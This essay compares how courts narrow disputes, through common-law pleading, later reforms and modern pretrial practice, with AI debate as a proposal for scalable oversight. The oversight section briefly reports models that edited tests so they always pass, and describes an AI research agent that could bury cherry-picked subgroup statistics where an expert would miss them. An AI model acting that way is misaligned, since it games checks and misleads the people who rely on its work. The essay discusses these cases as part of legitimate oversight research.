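# Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point in courts and in AI debate

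## What it means to reduce a dispute to one checkable point

Narrowing is any procedure that reduces a dispute to fewer or smaller questions. Courts have done it for centuries, because judges and juries have limited time and the parties to a lawsuit can disagree about almost anything. Since 2018, computer scientists have studied a similar idea called AI debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and they narrow the argument toward a point small enough for the judge to check.

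The crux of a dispute is a claim that, once settled, settles the dispute. In *Crux*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm define the term for one person's beliefs. A crux for a belief is a second belief that, if the person gave it up, would lead them to largely give up the first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the term to two AI systems, defining a crux as a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion found where the two arguments fail to match. This sense is looser, because addressing such a point may narrow the disagreement without ending it. Some disputes have no single crux. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a person who would drop a belief only if they lost two supporting beliefs together, so checking just one of them would not settle the dispute.

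A dispute can narrow in one step, as when two parties agree that they signed a contract on 3 May and argue only about what it means. In descent, the dispute narrows over repeated rounds, each moving from a claim to one of the subclaims that support it.

### Two bookkeepers and 1,024 entries

Suppose Ruth and Owen have each added up the same ledger of 1,024 entries. Ruth gets 51,310 and Owen gets 51,220. A judge has to decide between them but has no time to go through 1,024 receipts. She asks each for two subtotals, one for entries 1 to 512 and one for entries 513 to 1,024. Ruth gives 25,400 and 25,910, and Owen gives 25,400 and 25,820. The judge checks that each pair adds up to the total that person first gave. They agree on the first half, so she drops it and asks them to split the second half in the same way. She repeats this, each time splitting the half on which they differ.

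| Halvings so far | Entries still in dispute | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 51,310 | 51,220 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 25,910 | 25,820 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 13,050 | 12,960 |
| 3 | 641–768 | 6,540 | 6,450 |
| 4 | 705–768 | 3,330 | 3,240 |
| 5 | 705–736 | 1,735 | 1,645 |
| 6 | 705–720 | 940 | 850 |
| 7 | 705–712 | 560 | 470 |
| 8 | 709–712 | 365 | 275 |
| 9 | 709–710 | 262 | 172 |
| 10 | 709 | 210 | 120 |

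After ten halvings only entry 709 remains. The judge pulls the receipt, which reads 120, so Ruth has swapped two digits. The bookkeepers agreed on ten subtotals that together cover every other entry, so the judge can add them to the 120 to get a total of 51,220. She has done twenty short additions to test the splits and one longer addition at the end, and she has looked at one receipt. A ledger twice as long would take one more round, and a ledger of about a million entries would take twenty rounds.

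*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed AI debate, uses the same halving to count prime numbers. One debater, Alice, states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie below half of it. Her opponent, Bob, points to the half where he says she is lying. They repeat this until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can test quickly. Some deployed systems also use halving searches to settle disputes over long computations.

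The ledger procedure has five parts, and any procedure that does the same job needs some version of each. The first is that both sides commit to their positions. Ruth and Owen give their figures before they know where the judge will look next, and later figures have to add up to earlier ones. If Ruth could revise a subtotal whenever the judge turned to it, she could move her surplus of 90 into whichever half the judge wasn't examining, and the search would end at a receipt that matched her figure.

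The procedure also needs a rule that a point counts as agreed unless someone denies it. This rule saves the judge nearly all of her work, but if both bookkeepers, Ruth and Owen, misread entry 12 in the same way, she never sees the receipt for it and announces a wrong total. Settling their dispute gives her the truth about the ledger only if, for each entry, at least one of them is right.

The procedure then needs a rule for choosing which part of the dispute to examine next. In arithmetic this is easy, because two people who disagree on a total must also disagree on the subtotal for at least one half of the entries. If they disagree on both halves, however, finding one person's error in one half doesn't show whether the other person made an error elsewhere. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem with a game in which only Alice states figures, Bob picks which half to pursue, and Alice loses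 the whole game if the last figure is wrong. The rule is harsh, but Bob cannot win if all of Alice's figures are correct. Outside arithmetic, Bob may not know which subclaim is false, and much of the later theory of debate addresses that difficulty.

The narrowing must also end at a step the judge can check, such as a receipt. Some questions keep breaking into smaller ones without ever reaching such a step. *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives the example of nature versus nurture, where a debater might have to run studies over several generations to produce evidence that leaves little doubt.

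Last, a combining rule has to turn the answers about the parts into an answer about the whole. For the ledger, the rule is addition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines the general version as a simple procedure, which everyone accepts before the debate starts, that takes a claim, its subclaims and a yes or no for each subclaim, and returns a yes or no for the claim. It has to return the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. The rule might be that a claim holds if all its subclaims hold, or that it holds if most of them do. The choice matters because a single false subclaim always defeats the claim under the "all" rule but often makes no difference under the "most" rule.

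### Judging work that people cannot check

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments. A person rates a model's output, and training pushes the model toward outputs that people rate highly. This helps only as long as people can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. She cannot do others herself, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. In a third group of tasks, she can look at the finished work, read an explanation of it, and still miss what is wrong.

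Li and colleagues describe a hard case in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions on which competent people could differ. It also has unwritten requirements, for instance that a researcher should not compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss that this had happened. Cruder failures have already occurred in programming, where models in slightly misconfigured training environments have edited the tests so that they always pass.

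Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers face this problem in training, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it as a question of how to get a reliable reward signal from supervisors who are scarce, limited or weaker than the model. Debate is one proposed solution, in which a second, equally capable AI looks for the flaw and the human judges only the point their dispute comes down to. Ruth and Owen likewise did most of the work on the ledger, leaving little for the judge.

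### Terms from the theory of computation

To prove results about debate, theorists usually replace the human judge with a computer program of limited power. The standard limit is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A program that tries every number of up to *n* binary digits exceeds this limit, because there are 2^*n* of them and each extra digit doubles the work.

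P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time program can answer by itself. NP is the class of questions for which such a program can check a "yes" given the right evidence. For example, it may be very hard to work out whether a large conference can have a timetable without clashes, but an organiser can go through a finished timetable and check that it has none. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Counting the primes in an enormous run of numbers fits here, since the program tries the numbers one after another and has to remember only the current number and the count so far. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it. The best-known theoretical claim for debate is that, with perfect play, a polynomial-time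 judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

Theorists judge a protocol (the rules of such a game) by two standards. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win no matter what the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim no matter what its defender does. Many protocols meet these standards only with high probability.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a related setting with one AI and one human checker, and they set a numerical target for each standard. The human should accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ. These targets conflict because the human can make mistakes, so each further check that could expose a false claim could also lead the human to reject a true one. Suppose the judge of the ledger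 handles each of the ten rounds and the final receipt correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. She gets all eleven right only about 90 percent of the time.

Small checks therefore help only if each is enough easier than one big check to make up for their number. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person has to verify the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Five small random checks meet both targets, but multiplying the matrices in full with the same total effort does not. The researchers assumed the mental load of each task rather than measuring it in people.

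Often there is no receipt, and the last step is a matter of opinion, such as whether a published study used a sound method. Theorists of debate model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each question. Each question is called a query, and a good protocol needs few of them. In the ledger case, looking at the receipt would be the only query, since any program can do the additions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the human in the oracle model cannot be wrong, because the human's answers define what is correct. In their own model, the human checker can misjudge even a check that somebody has laid out in advance.

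### Terms from the courtroom

At the start of a civil case in an American federal court, the plaintiff states a claim in a complaint and the defendant replies in an answer. According to the U.S. Courts' *Handbook for Trial Jurors*, the points on which the two documents disagree are the issues of fact and law, which the judge sometimes sets out in a pretrial order after consulting the lawyers. For example, whether a company delivered the goods is an issue of fact, and whether an unsigned agreement can bind the company is an issue of law.

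In a jury trial, the judge decides the law and the jury decides the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 4* (2022) traces this division to the Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it. According to the report, a judge may still direct the jury's attention by pointing out evidence she thinks especially important, or by requiring the jury to answer specific questions along with its general verdict. Juries tried 5.5 percent of civil cases in 1962 and less than 1 percent in 2013.

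The line between fact and law is less clear than the handbook makes it look. Warner (2005), in *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions*, calls a law dictionary's definition of a "mixed question" perfectly circular. In one case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the issue was whether a dock worker's employer had acted reasonably in failing to prevent his injury. The jury decided, a court of appeals overruled it as a matter of law, and the Supreme Court held that the issue belonged to the jury. So parties with a single narrow issue before them can still disagree about who gets to decide it.

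Courts also need a rule for when evidence, such as a receipt, is missing. The burden of proof determines who loses in that situation. According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a plaintiff who bears the burden of showing that something happened loses if nobody introduces evidence that it did. A separate rule sets how convincing the evidence must be. In a civil case the plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the government has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the U.S. Courts page *Types of Juries*. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives had sued for overtime pay, and the employer had to prove that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence and ruled against the employer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that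 the employer only had to show that the exemption more likely than not applied.

Several people have noticed that AI debate resembles a trial. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester, a lawyer who ran a small debate experiment, likens it to adversarial litigation, in which each side has a reason to bring out the best evidence. An essay on a forum for AI safety research looks for lessons in the law of evidence. American courts may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading or unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof, and they restrict evidence about a person's character and reports of what somebody said outside court. The essay proposes that developers could train debaters to avoid the kinds of arguments courts have learned to distrust, or have a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. One reader doubted that these rules had developed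 to serve the truth. The author replied that they mostly had, but conceded exceptions such as the confidentiality of what clients tell their lawyers.

This kind of screening is different from narrowing. A rule of evidence might stop Owen from telling the judge that Ruth once lost a job for carelessness. The judge would probably reason better without hearing that, but she would still have 1,024 receipts to examine.

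## Common-law pleading, which forced each case to a single issue

In England's common-law courts, the two sides to a lawsuit had to narrow the dispute themselves before trial. They exchanged statements, called pleadings, until one side asserted something the other denied, and a jury then tried that point alone. Perry's *Common-Law Pleading* (1897), a textbook for law students, traces the method back to the reign of Henry II in the twelfth century. It lasted, with changes, until the 1870s. Lawyers at first spoke their pleadings aloud before the judges. According to Blume's *Theory of Pleading* (1949), written pleadings gradually replaced spoken ones in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

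The plaintiff began with a declaration, which set out the claim. Unless the defendant had a preliminary objection, such as that the court had no power over the case, he then had three choices. He could demur, which meant accepting the plaintiff's facts and disputing only whether they gave the plaintiff any right in law. He could traverse, which meant denying a fact. Or he could confess and avoid, which meant admitting the plaintiff's facts and adding a new one that took away their effect, such as that the plaintiff had since forgiven the debt.

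A demurrer went to the judges and a traverse normally went to a jury, so either one ended the exchange. After a confession and avoidance, the plaintiff had to answer the new fact, with the same three choices. Stephen's *Principles of Pleading in Civil Actions Under the Common-Law System* (1901; first published in 1824) lists the turns in order: declaration, plea, replication, rejoinder, surrejoinder, rebutter and surrebutter. Later turns had no names, because cases very rarely went that far.

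Stephen also explains why the exchange had to end. A party could prolong it only by confessing and avoiding, which required a new relevant fact each time. No case has an endless supply of those, so eventually someone had to demur or deny. Pleading had no fixed limit on the number of turns, unlike the bookkeepers' halvings, which were certain to finish in ten rounds. But the turns after the seventh had no names, which suggests that few exchanges went that far.

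### The rules that made the exchange converge

Several other rules stopped each side from answering everything at once and changing its story later. Without them, taking turns would not have narrowed the dispute much.

A fact that a party did not deny counted as admitted. Blume shows that when the exchange ended in a denial, the court took as true every properly stated fact in the earlier pleadings except the one in dispute. The jury decided that fact, and the judges then worked out from the record who had won. Nobody presented evidence on the other facts, so the judges did not weigh any.

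Each pleading could also contain only one answer. Lawyers called a breach of this rule duplicity, meaning doubleness rather than deceit. A defendant could not plead both that he had paid and that the plaintiff had released him. He could plead several facts if together they made up one answer, for instance that the plaintiff had appointed an agent and that he had paid that agent. Stephen thought courts insisted on a single issue because pleading was once oral and judges had to remember the whole dispute.

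A party also could not depart from the ground he had taken earlier. If the defendant's plea relied on a release, his rejoinder had to defend that release and could not claim instead that he had paid. This rule held each side to its position, much as the bookkeepers had to stand by their subtotals. Without it, a party who was losing on one point could have switched to another in each new pleading.

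The issue also had to be material, meaning that its answer would decide the case. Stephen gives the example of a bond that obliges the defendant to pay a penalty unless he pays ten pounds ten shillings by a certain day. The defendant pleads that he paid ten pounds. The plaintiff should demur, since part payment is no defence, but he denies the payment instead, and the jury tries that question. Neither possible verdict establishes whether the defendant paid the full sum, so the court does not know who should win. It would then order a repleader, which sent the parties back to plead a better issue.

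Finally, the issue had to be certain, which meant that the pleadings had to give the time, place and other particulars. Perry explains that early jurors were witnesses. The sheriff chose them from the neighbourhood where the events had happened, so he had to know the place. A precise issue also made it possible to recognise a question that somebody tried to bring to court again.

### A debt on a bond

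Suppose Marsh signed and sealed a bond promising to pay Cobb £100, and Cobb sues him for the money. Marsh produces a release, a sealed document in which Cobb gave up the debt. Cobb says that Marsh locked him up until he signed it. Stephen prints the legal forms for an exchange like this in a suit over a lease, and the same steps work for a bond.

| Turn | Move | What the party says | What he concedes |
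|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration (Cobb) | Opening claim | Marsh sealed a bond for £100 and has not paid | Nothing yet |
| Plea (Marsh) | Confession and avoidance | Cobb later released the debt | The bond is his, and he has not paid it |
| Replication (Cobb) | Confession and avoidance | Marsh imprisoned him until he signed the release | He did sign and seal the release |
| Rejoinder (Marsh) | Traverse | Cobb signed freely | No further facts, but he loses any objection to the wording of the replication |

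Cobb then adds a set phrase accepting the issue, and the case goes to a jury. The jurors decide only whether Marsh forced Cobb to sign the release. They hear no evidence about whether the seal on the bond is genuine, whether Marsh has paid or whether the release is a forgery. If Marsh did force him, the release fails, and Cobb collects on a bond that Marsh has already admitted. If Cobb signed freely, the release stands and he gets nothing. Whether Marsh forced Cobb to sign is a crux in the strict sense, because either answer settles the dispute.

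Marsh could have demurred to the replication instead if he thought a release was legally binding even when signed in captivity. That would have conceded the imprisonment and left the judges with a question of law, so there would have been no jury trial. The move was risky because the judges' ruling could end the case. They also had to review the whole record before giving judgment, so if they found Marsh's own plea of release bad in substance, he could lose on his own demurrer even if Cobb's replication was bad too.

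Marsh denied the imprisonment, which let him save most of his legal argument for later. The judges had to examine the record again after the verdict, so he could still argue then that the imprisonment made no difference. Perry quotes advice from an old report, *Lord Cromwell's Case*, that lawyers should contest the facts first and argue the law afterwards. This was sensible advice for a client with a good chance before the jury, but it meant that jurors might spend a day on a question whose answer turned out not to matter.

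### Why the system failed

The rule of one answer could remove a good defence along with the bad ones. Perry reprints a teaching example in which A sues Z on a bond for $1,000. Z answers that he was under age when he signed, that the bond involved an illegally high rate of interest, that it is not his deed, and that A later released him from it. The court makes him choose one defence, and he chooses the release. A replies that Z obtained the release by violent threats, and that A had only left it with a third person, to take effect if Z delivered a horse the next day. The court makes A choose too, and he chooses the second reply. Z says that he offered the horse and A refused it, but A denies that there was any offer. The jury finds for A on that issue, and Z has to pay the $1,000 with interest, although his other three defences were never tried.

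The court made Z give up the issue of his age while it was still in dispute, although Perry presents this as a model of how pleading sets aside whatever is not in dispute until only the real question remains. If Z really was under age, he lost a case he could have won, and no jury ever heard about his age.

The example also exposes a weakness in treating silence as admission. Blume says the only reason to assume such facts were true was that the defendant had chosen not to deny them, and presumably would have if he could. That presumption is reasonable when a party can deny a fact without giving up another defence. A defendant allowed only one answer picks the defence he thinks he can prove, so his other concessions are weak evidence of what happened. Lawyers understood this and used a formula called a protestation to stop a concession in one lawsuit from binding the client in another.

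Pleading could let through false statements as well as forced concessions. When pleading was oral, lawyers' unwillingness to say what they disbelieved gave some protection. *Pleading and Proof at Common Law* (1936) describes a fifteenth-century case in which a man told his lawyers to plead that floods had kept him from the trial. They refused because they doubted the story. He had a court clerk write down the plea and took the paper to one of the lawyers, who handed it in without reading it. The chief justice objected that such papers would let suspicious claims in unnoticed. Written pleading still became the normal practice, and Blume says that a pleading then became no more than an allegation.

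Parliament relaxed the single-answer rule in 1705, when it allowed a defendant to plead several defences to one claim. Each defence then began its own line of pleading, which still narrowed to a single issue. A case could therefore end with several issues, perhaps one for the judges and another for the jury.

Parties also lost over mistakes that had nothing to do with who was in the right. Nelson, in *The Reform of Common Law Pleading in Massachusetts 1760-1830* (1973), studied the court records of Massachusetts, which had adopted the English rules. A plaintiff had to name the correct form of action, one of a fixed list of types of lawsuit. One plaintiff sued in "trespass" over the blocking of water to a mill dam, and the court dismissed his suit because the correct form was "case". In 1761 a court dismissed another suit because the plaintiff had described it as a "plea of review" one time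 too few. Plaintiffs could usually start again, so they lost money and time to these mistakes more often than they lost the claim itself. Suing could be expensive. In one 1774 suit, the winner recovered 30 shillings in damages and the costs came to more than £24, although Nelson attributes much of the expense of suing to high court fees and repeated trials.

English courts could be just as exacting. *Pleading and Proof at Common Law* mentions a man who sued for slander over the words "this is my umbrella, and he stole it from my back door". The evidence showed that the defendant had said "it is my umbrella", and the court rejected that part of the claim. The article also reports a count by the legal scholar C. B. Whittier, who found that under the old system appeal courts reversed a decision on a point of pleading in one case in eleven.

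Defendants could avoid most of these dangers by pleading what lawyers called the general issue, a standard blanket denial available in most forms of action, but this defeated the purpose of pleading. In a suit for trespass the defendant said that he was not guilty, and in a suit for an ordinary debt he said that he did not owe the money. A defendant could say he owed nothing either because he had never bought the goods or because he had already paid for them, so the plaintiff often arrived at trial with no idea which defence he would face.

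The general issue was broader in some actions than in others. In an action on a sealed bond, the defendant pleaded it by saying that the document was not his deed. Perry explains that this plea covered defences that made the bond void from the start, such as the signer's insanity. The defendant had to plead specifically any defence that only allowed him to escape the bond, such as being under age or having signed under duress. Marsh could not have relied on his release under this plea, because the bond was still his deed after the release. In most other actions, according to *The General Denial in Missouri* (1941), the defendant could use the general issue to prove either that the plaintiff had never had a claim or that something had since ended it, so the plaintiff could no longer tell from the pleadings which defence to expect.

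A defendant therefore had little reason to plead in detail. Nelson found that special pleading, which meant setting out a particular defence, was rare in Massachusetts before the Revolution. Probably only a minority of cases there followed the step-by-step exchange that textbooks describe, and the usual case went to trial as soon as the defendant entered a general denial.

### The Hilary Rules of 1834

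English judges tried to close this escape with new rules, which they issued in the winter (Hilary) term of 1834 under a power Parliament had given them in 1833. Nevile and Manning's *Reports of Cases Argued and Determined in the Court of King's Bench* (1835) prints the text. In a suit for breach of a promise, a defendant who pleaded the general issue would now deny only that he had made the promise, or the facts from which the law would imply one. To rely on payment, a release, fraud, illegality or having been under age, he had to say so in his pleading.

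The rules illustrate this with an insurance policy. An insurer who pleaded the general issue denied only that he had signed the policy, not that the ship had sunk. If his defence was that the ship had been unfit to sail, he had to plead that separately. When the claim was on a cheque-like document such as a bill of exchange, the defendant could not plead the general issue at all and had to deny a specific step, such as having accepted the bill.

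Defendants had been free to plead several defences since 1705, but the judges also required each defence to rest on a distinct ground. A defendant could plead both payment and a release, but not payment on the due date and, separately, payment after it, since those were two versions of the same story. If he failed to establish a distinct defence under each plea at trial, he paid the costs of the extra pleas.

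Historians have judged the rules harshly for making the old faults of special pleading worse. Special pleading had been full of traps, but defendants could often avoid it. The new rules required it even for ordinary defences such as payment. Nelson calls the effect of the reforms minimal and cites an earlier writer who thought they had delayed real change by about twenty years.

Whittier found that reversals on points of pleading fell from one case in eleven to one in thirty-three under the Hilary Rules, which complicates this judgment. The judges had gained wider powers to correct mismatches between pleading and proof at trial, which may explain part of the drop. But his figures cover only decisions that an appeal court overturned, so they leave out people who lost on a slip and did not appeal, and those who paid to correct their pleadings or settled because they feared a mistake. The rules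 could therefore have reduced reversals and still made life harder for most defendants.

Parliament did not apply the new policy consistently. According to Hansard, the record of its debates, an MP named Pryme praised the rules in 1836 but complained about the exceptions. Acts on subjects as varied as fisheries and omnibuses still contained a clause that let a defendant plead the general issue and bring in any special defence at trial. Pryme said such clauses allowed defendants to take advantage of plaintiffs.

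### From single issues to fair notice

New York went further in 1848, when it adopted a code of procedure that the lawyer David Dudley Field had promoted. Under the code, plaintiffs no longer had to choose among the old forms of action, and both sides stated their facts in ordinary language. Missouri followed in 1849. A defendant there filed one answer that denied whatever he disputed in the plaintiff's statement and set out any new facts he relied on. Nelson argues that the change was gradual in Massachusetts, where the courts had been loosening the old rules for more than half a century before legislators acted.

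Judge Selden gave one of the best defences of the old system in *Knowles v. Gee* (1850), a New York case he had to decide under the new system. The defendant had filed a long, detailed answer, and his opponent asked the court to strike out the irrelevant parts. Selden began by claiming that nearly every legal dispute depends on one or two points, and that the whole dispute ends once a court has settled them. The purpose of pleading is to find those points. Under the common-law rules, the parties did this themselves and brought the judge a specific question to decide. In the court of chancery, which decided cases without a jury, each side told its whole story and the judge had to find the disagreement.

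Selden thought that long narratives could work in chancery, because its judge could take as long as he liked and decided both the facts and the law. A judge in a jury trial had little time, and he had to separate the questions of law from those he would leave to the jury. To expect him to find the issue in two long narratives would, Selden wrote, "discard all common sense". He held that the new code still required each side to state only the facts essential to its case and leave out the evidence for them. He granted the motion and gave the defendant ten days to amend.

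He admitted that the old system had not worked well. Its "sole vice", he wrote, was that through ignorance or error the parties could end up with an issue that missed the real merits of the case. He later said that it had fallen because it favoured skilful pleaders over unskilful ones. These complaints have the same source as the advantage he praised. The parties spared the judge the work of finding the issue, so the result was only as good as their lawyers. His opening claim is also hard to reconcile with the strict version of the rule. If some disputes turn on two points, a procedure that allows only one will decide some of them wrongly. An encyclopedia article on *Common-Law Pleading* concludes, more harshly, that reducing every case to one claim and one answer created more problems than it solved.

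England reformed its procedure in stages during the 1850s and replaced the old system with the Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875. By Whittier's count, reversals on points of pleading then fell to one case in 605, which is strong evidence that cases no longer failed on slips as they once had. The count doesn't measure how much work the judge had to do instead, which was Selden's worry.

By the early twentieth century, American ideas about the purpose of pleadings had changed. Blume quotes a 1910 report by the legal scholar Roscoe Pound for the American Bar Association, which listed four purposes: to give the judgment a formal basis, to separate law from fact, to show what a court had already decided in case the same dispute came back, and to give each side notice of what the other would claim. Pound wanted to drop the formal basis and emphasize notice, which he thought would serve the remaining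 purposes at least as well. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in 1938, largely follow this approach. Under them, the plaintiff must give a short and plain statement of the claim, and a defendant may plead several defences even if they contradict one another, so Z could have kept all four of his.

The rule that silence admits a fact survived these changes. Blume cites a 1947 North Carolina case in which a power company claimed an existing right over another party's land, and the landowner's answer did not deny it. The court treated the admission as equal to a jury's finding and ruled that evidence on the point was irrelevant. But under notice pleading, a defendant can deny far more than he seriously means to contest, so most of the narrowing now happens later in the case, through formal admissions and pretrial orders.

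## Stipulations, admissions and pretrial orders in modern courts

In American federal courts, the parties and the judge now remove points from dispute a few at a time before trial, and several may remain when it starts. Suppose a bakery has a fire and sues the company that made its oven. The complaint makes five allegations: the bakery bought the oven from the company, the company installed it in March, the thermostat was faulty, the fault caused the fire, and the fire cost the bakery $80,000.

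### From the answer to the trial

Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the company must respond to each allegation by admitting it, denying it, or saying that it does not know enough to do either, which counts as a denial. As at common law, silence counts as an admission, except about the amount of damages. So if the company admits the sale, says nothing about the installation and denies the rest, the sale and the installation are no longer in dispute. Denying an allegation takes little effort at this stage, since a lawyer needs only a reasonable basis for a denial and can deny several paragraphs in one sentence.

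Under Rule 36, the bakery can then send the company a list of statements and ask it to admit each one. The statements can cover facts, the application of law to fact, opinions about either, and whether a document is genuine, according to Counsel Stack's online copy of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The bakery might ask the company to admit that the fire started inside the oven. The company has 30 days to reply, and silence again counts as an admission. According to the American Bar Association's *Burden on Responding Party*, a party also in effect admits a statement if its reply neither denies the statement specifically nor explains in detail why it cannot answer.

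An admission under this rule is stronger than evidence, because courts will reject evidence that contradicts it. The company can withdraw it only with the judge's permission. D.C. Courts' *Rule 36. Requests for Admission*, a local rule that closely follows the federal one, allows withdrawal if it would help the court reach the merits and would not unfairly damage the other side's case. The admission has no effect in any other lawsuit, so a company facing claims over fifty fires can concede a point to one bakery without conceding it to the rest. Common-law pleaders used the protestation for much the same purpose. The committee that revised the federal rule wanted admissions to remove issues where possible and make the remaining ones easier to prove, according to its note reprinted in Crushendo's *Rule 36*.

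Under Rule 16, the judge becomes directly involved through conferences before trial. Justia's *Rule 16*, a copy of the 2013 text, lists formulating and simplifying the issues as the first matter to consider. Each side must authorize at least one of its lawyers to make stipulations, which are binding agreements to treat a point as settled. The judge then issues an order that controls the rest of the case. After the final conference before trial, the judge may change that order only to prevent "manifest injustice". A party therefore usually loses the right to raise any issue it left out of the order, even one it had pleaded.

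Some judges make the lawyers do most of the narrowing. Virden, a federal magistrate judge, orders opposing lawyers to agree on the real issues and drop any in the pleadings that nobody contests. They then draft a single order together, and the final conference deals with whatever they could not agree on.

Schuh (2016), in *Curbing Judicial Discretion in Pretrial Conferences*, objects that Rule 16 gives judges almost unlimited discretion and no real standards for using it, which can make the conferences unfair. A party may find it hard to refuse a judge's suggestion to drop a claim, because the same judge will probably rule on its later requests. This pressure matters more in multidistrict litigation, where one judge handles many similar lawsuits together. The Supreme Court (2025) added Rule 16.1, which took effect that December, to guide the first steps in such litigation. Multidistrict cases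 make up well over half of federal civil cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule on Multidistrict Litigation's First Steps Goes Into Effect* (2025).

A judge can also settle a fact that nobody has conceded. Either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that no important fact is genuinely in dispute. If the judge cannot decide the whole case that way, Rule 56(g) allows her to declare individual facts established (Justia, *Rule 56*). Suppose the bakery's engineer reports that the thermostat had stuck, and the company has no evidence against this. The judge can treat the fault as proved, and the trial would then cover only whether it caused the fire and how much the bakery lost.

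### What the parties can agree on, and who frames the issues

The bakery and the company can stipulate that the thermostat was faulty, and the court will normally accept this without checking. They cannot stipulate that a product-safety statute covers ovens if it does not. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this limit in *Swift & Co. v. Hocking Valley Railway* (1917), saying that lawyers could not control a court by agreeing on a question of law. One reason is that a ruling on the statute may guide later cases between people who never agreed to the stipulation, while a finding about one thermostat mostly concerns the two parties. The limit is less strict in practice, because a party can decline to make a legal argument, and courts often do not consider arguments that no party has made.

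In India, the judge identifies the issues under Order XIV of the Code of Civil Procedure. She reads both sides' pleadings, hears from the parties or their lawyers, and writes down a separate issue for each important point in dispute. She can add or strike out issues until she gives her decision, and she normally has to rule on all of them. Indian courts have kept the common-law idea of an issue but do not require that there be only one. Selden thought identifying the issues was too much for a trial judge, but Indian judges usually sit without a jury.

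In England, lawyers in larger commercial cases draft a list of the main issues, and the judge reviews it with them at a hearing. Courts can also order the two sides' expert witnesses to meet and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. In the bakery case, the experts might agree that the fire began inside the oven but disagree about whether the thermostat or a build-up of grease started it. Experts owe their first duty to the court, so they may concede points that a lawyer would keep contesting. Their agreement does not bind the parties unless the parties accept it, but a party that rejects its own expert's view will have trouble persuading the judge.

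### Christian Legal Society v. Martinez

In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), the Supreme Court split five to four, and the justices disagreed about which question the parties had brought to them. Hastings College of the Law, a public law school in California, let registered student groups apply for money and use its rooms, name and communication channels. In September 2004 a chapter of the Christian Legal Society applied to register. The chapter required members to sign a statement of faith, and it excluded students who held other religious beliefs or engaged in what it called "unrepentant homosexual conduct". Hastings rejected the application under its written Nondiscrimination Policy, which prohibited discrimination on grounds including religion and sexual orientation. The society sued the following month.

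The society argued that the written policy treated religious groups worse than others, because a political club could require its members to share its politics but a religious club could not require a shared faith. In its answer of May 2005, Hastings admitted that the policy let political, social and cultural groups choose members who were dedicated to their ideas. But two months later, its dean testified that a registered group had to accept any student who wanted to join.

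In December 2005, both sides signed a joint stipulation of facts stating that Hastings required registered groups to let any student join or seek a leadership position, "regardless of their status or beliefs". The Democratic Caucus, for example, could not turn away Republicans.

This stipulation changed the legal question. Under the written policy, the question was whether a public school could stop religious groups from selecting members by belief while allowing political groups to do so. The stipulated policy, which the justices called the all-comers policy, barred every group from selecting by belief, so the society had to show that a school could not apply that rule to every group.

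Justice Ginsburg held the society to the stipulation in her majority opinion, which FindLaw reprints. She relied on a long-standing rule that parties cannot contradict facts they have stipulated, or claim on appeal that they left out an important one. In its briefs to the lower courts, the society had also described the all-comers policy as Hastings's rule. She held that the stipulation replaced Hastings's earlier answer wherever the two conflicted. The policy's start date did not matter, because the society was asking only for an order about its future treatment. The majority then upheld the all-comers policy as reasonable and neutral between viewpoints.

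Justice Alito, in dissent, agreed that the stipulation bound the society but read it more narrowly than the majority did. The society had agreed that the all-comers policy existed in December 2005, but not that Hastings had used it to reject the society in 2004. The same stipulation recorded that Hastings had cited the written policy at the time. Alito also noted that Hastings had registered other groups despite their restrictive membership rules, such as a pro-life group that let only students committed to its mission vote and La Raza, which reserved voting membership for students "of Raza background". He objected that the majority held the society to its stipulation without holding Hastings to the admission in its answer.

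In the transcript of the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Christian Legal Society Chapter v. Martinez*, a justice asks both lawyers to explain what case they have brought, since they seem to disagree. According to a FindLaw commentary, the majority and the dissent addressed two very different cases. The commentary also notes that Justice Scalia joined Alito's dissent even though he had reminded the society more than once at the argument that its own stipulation blocked its claims.

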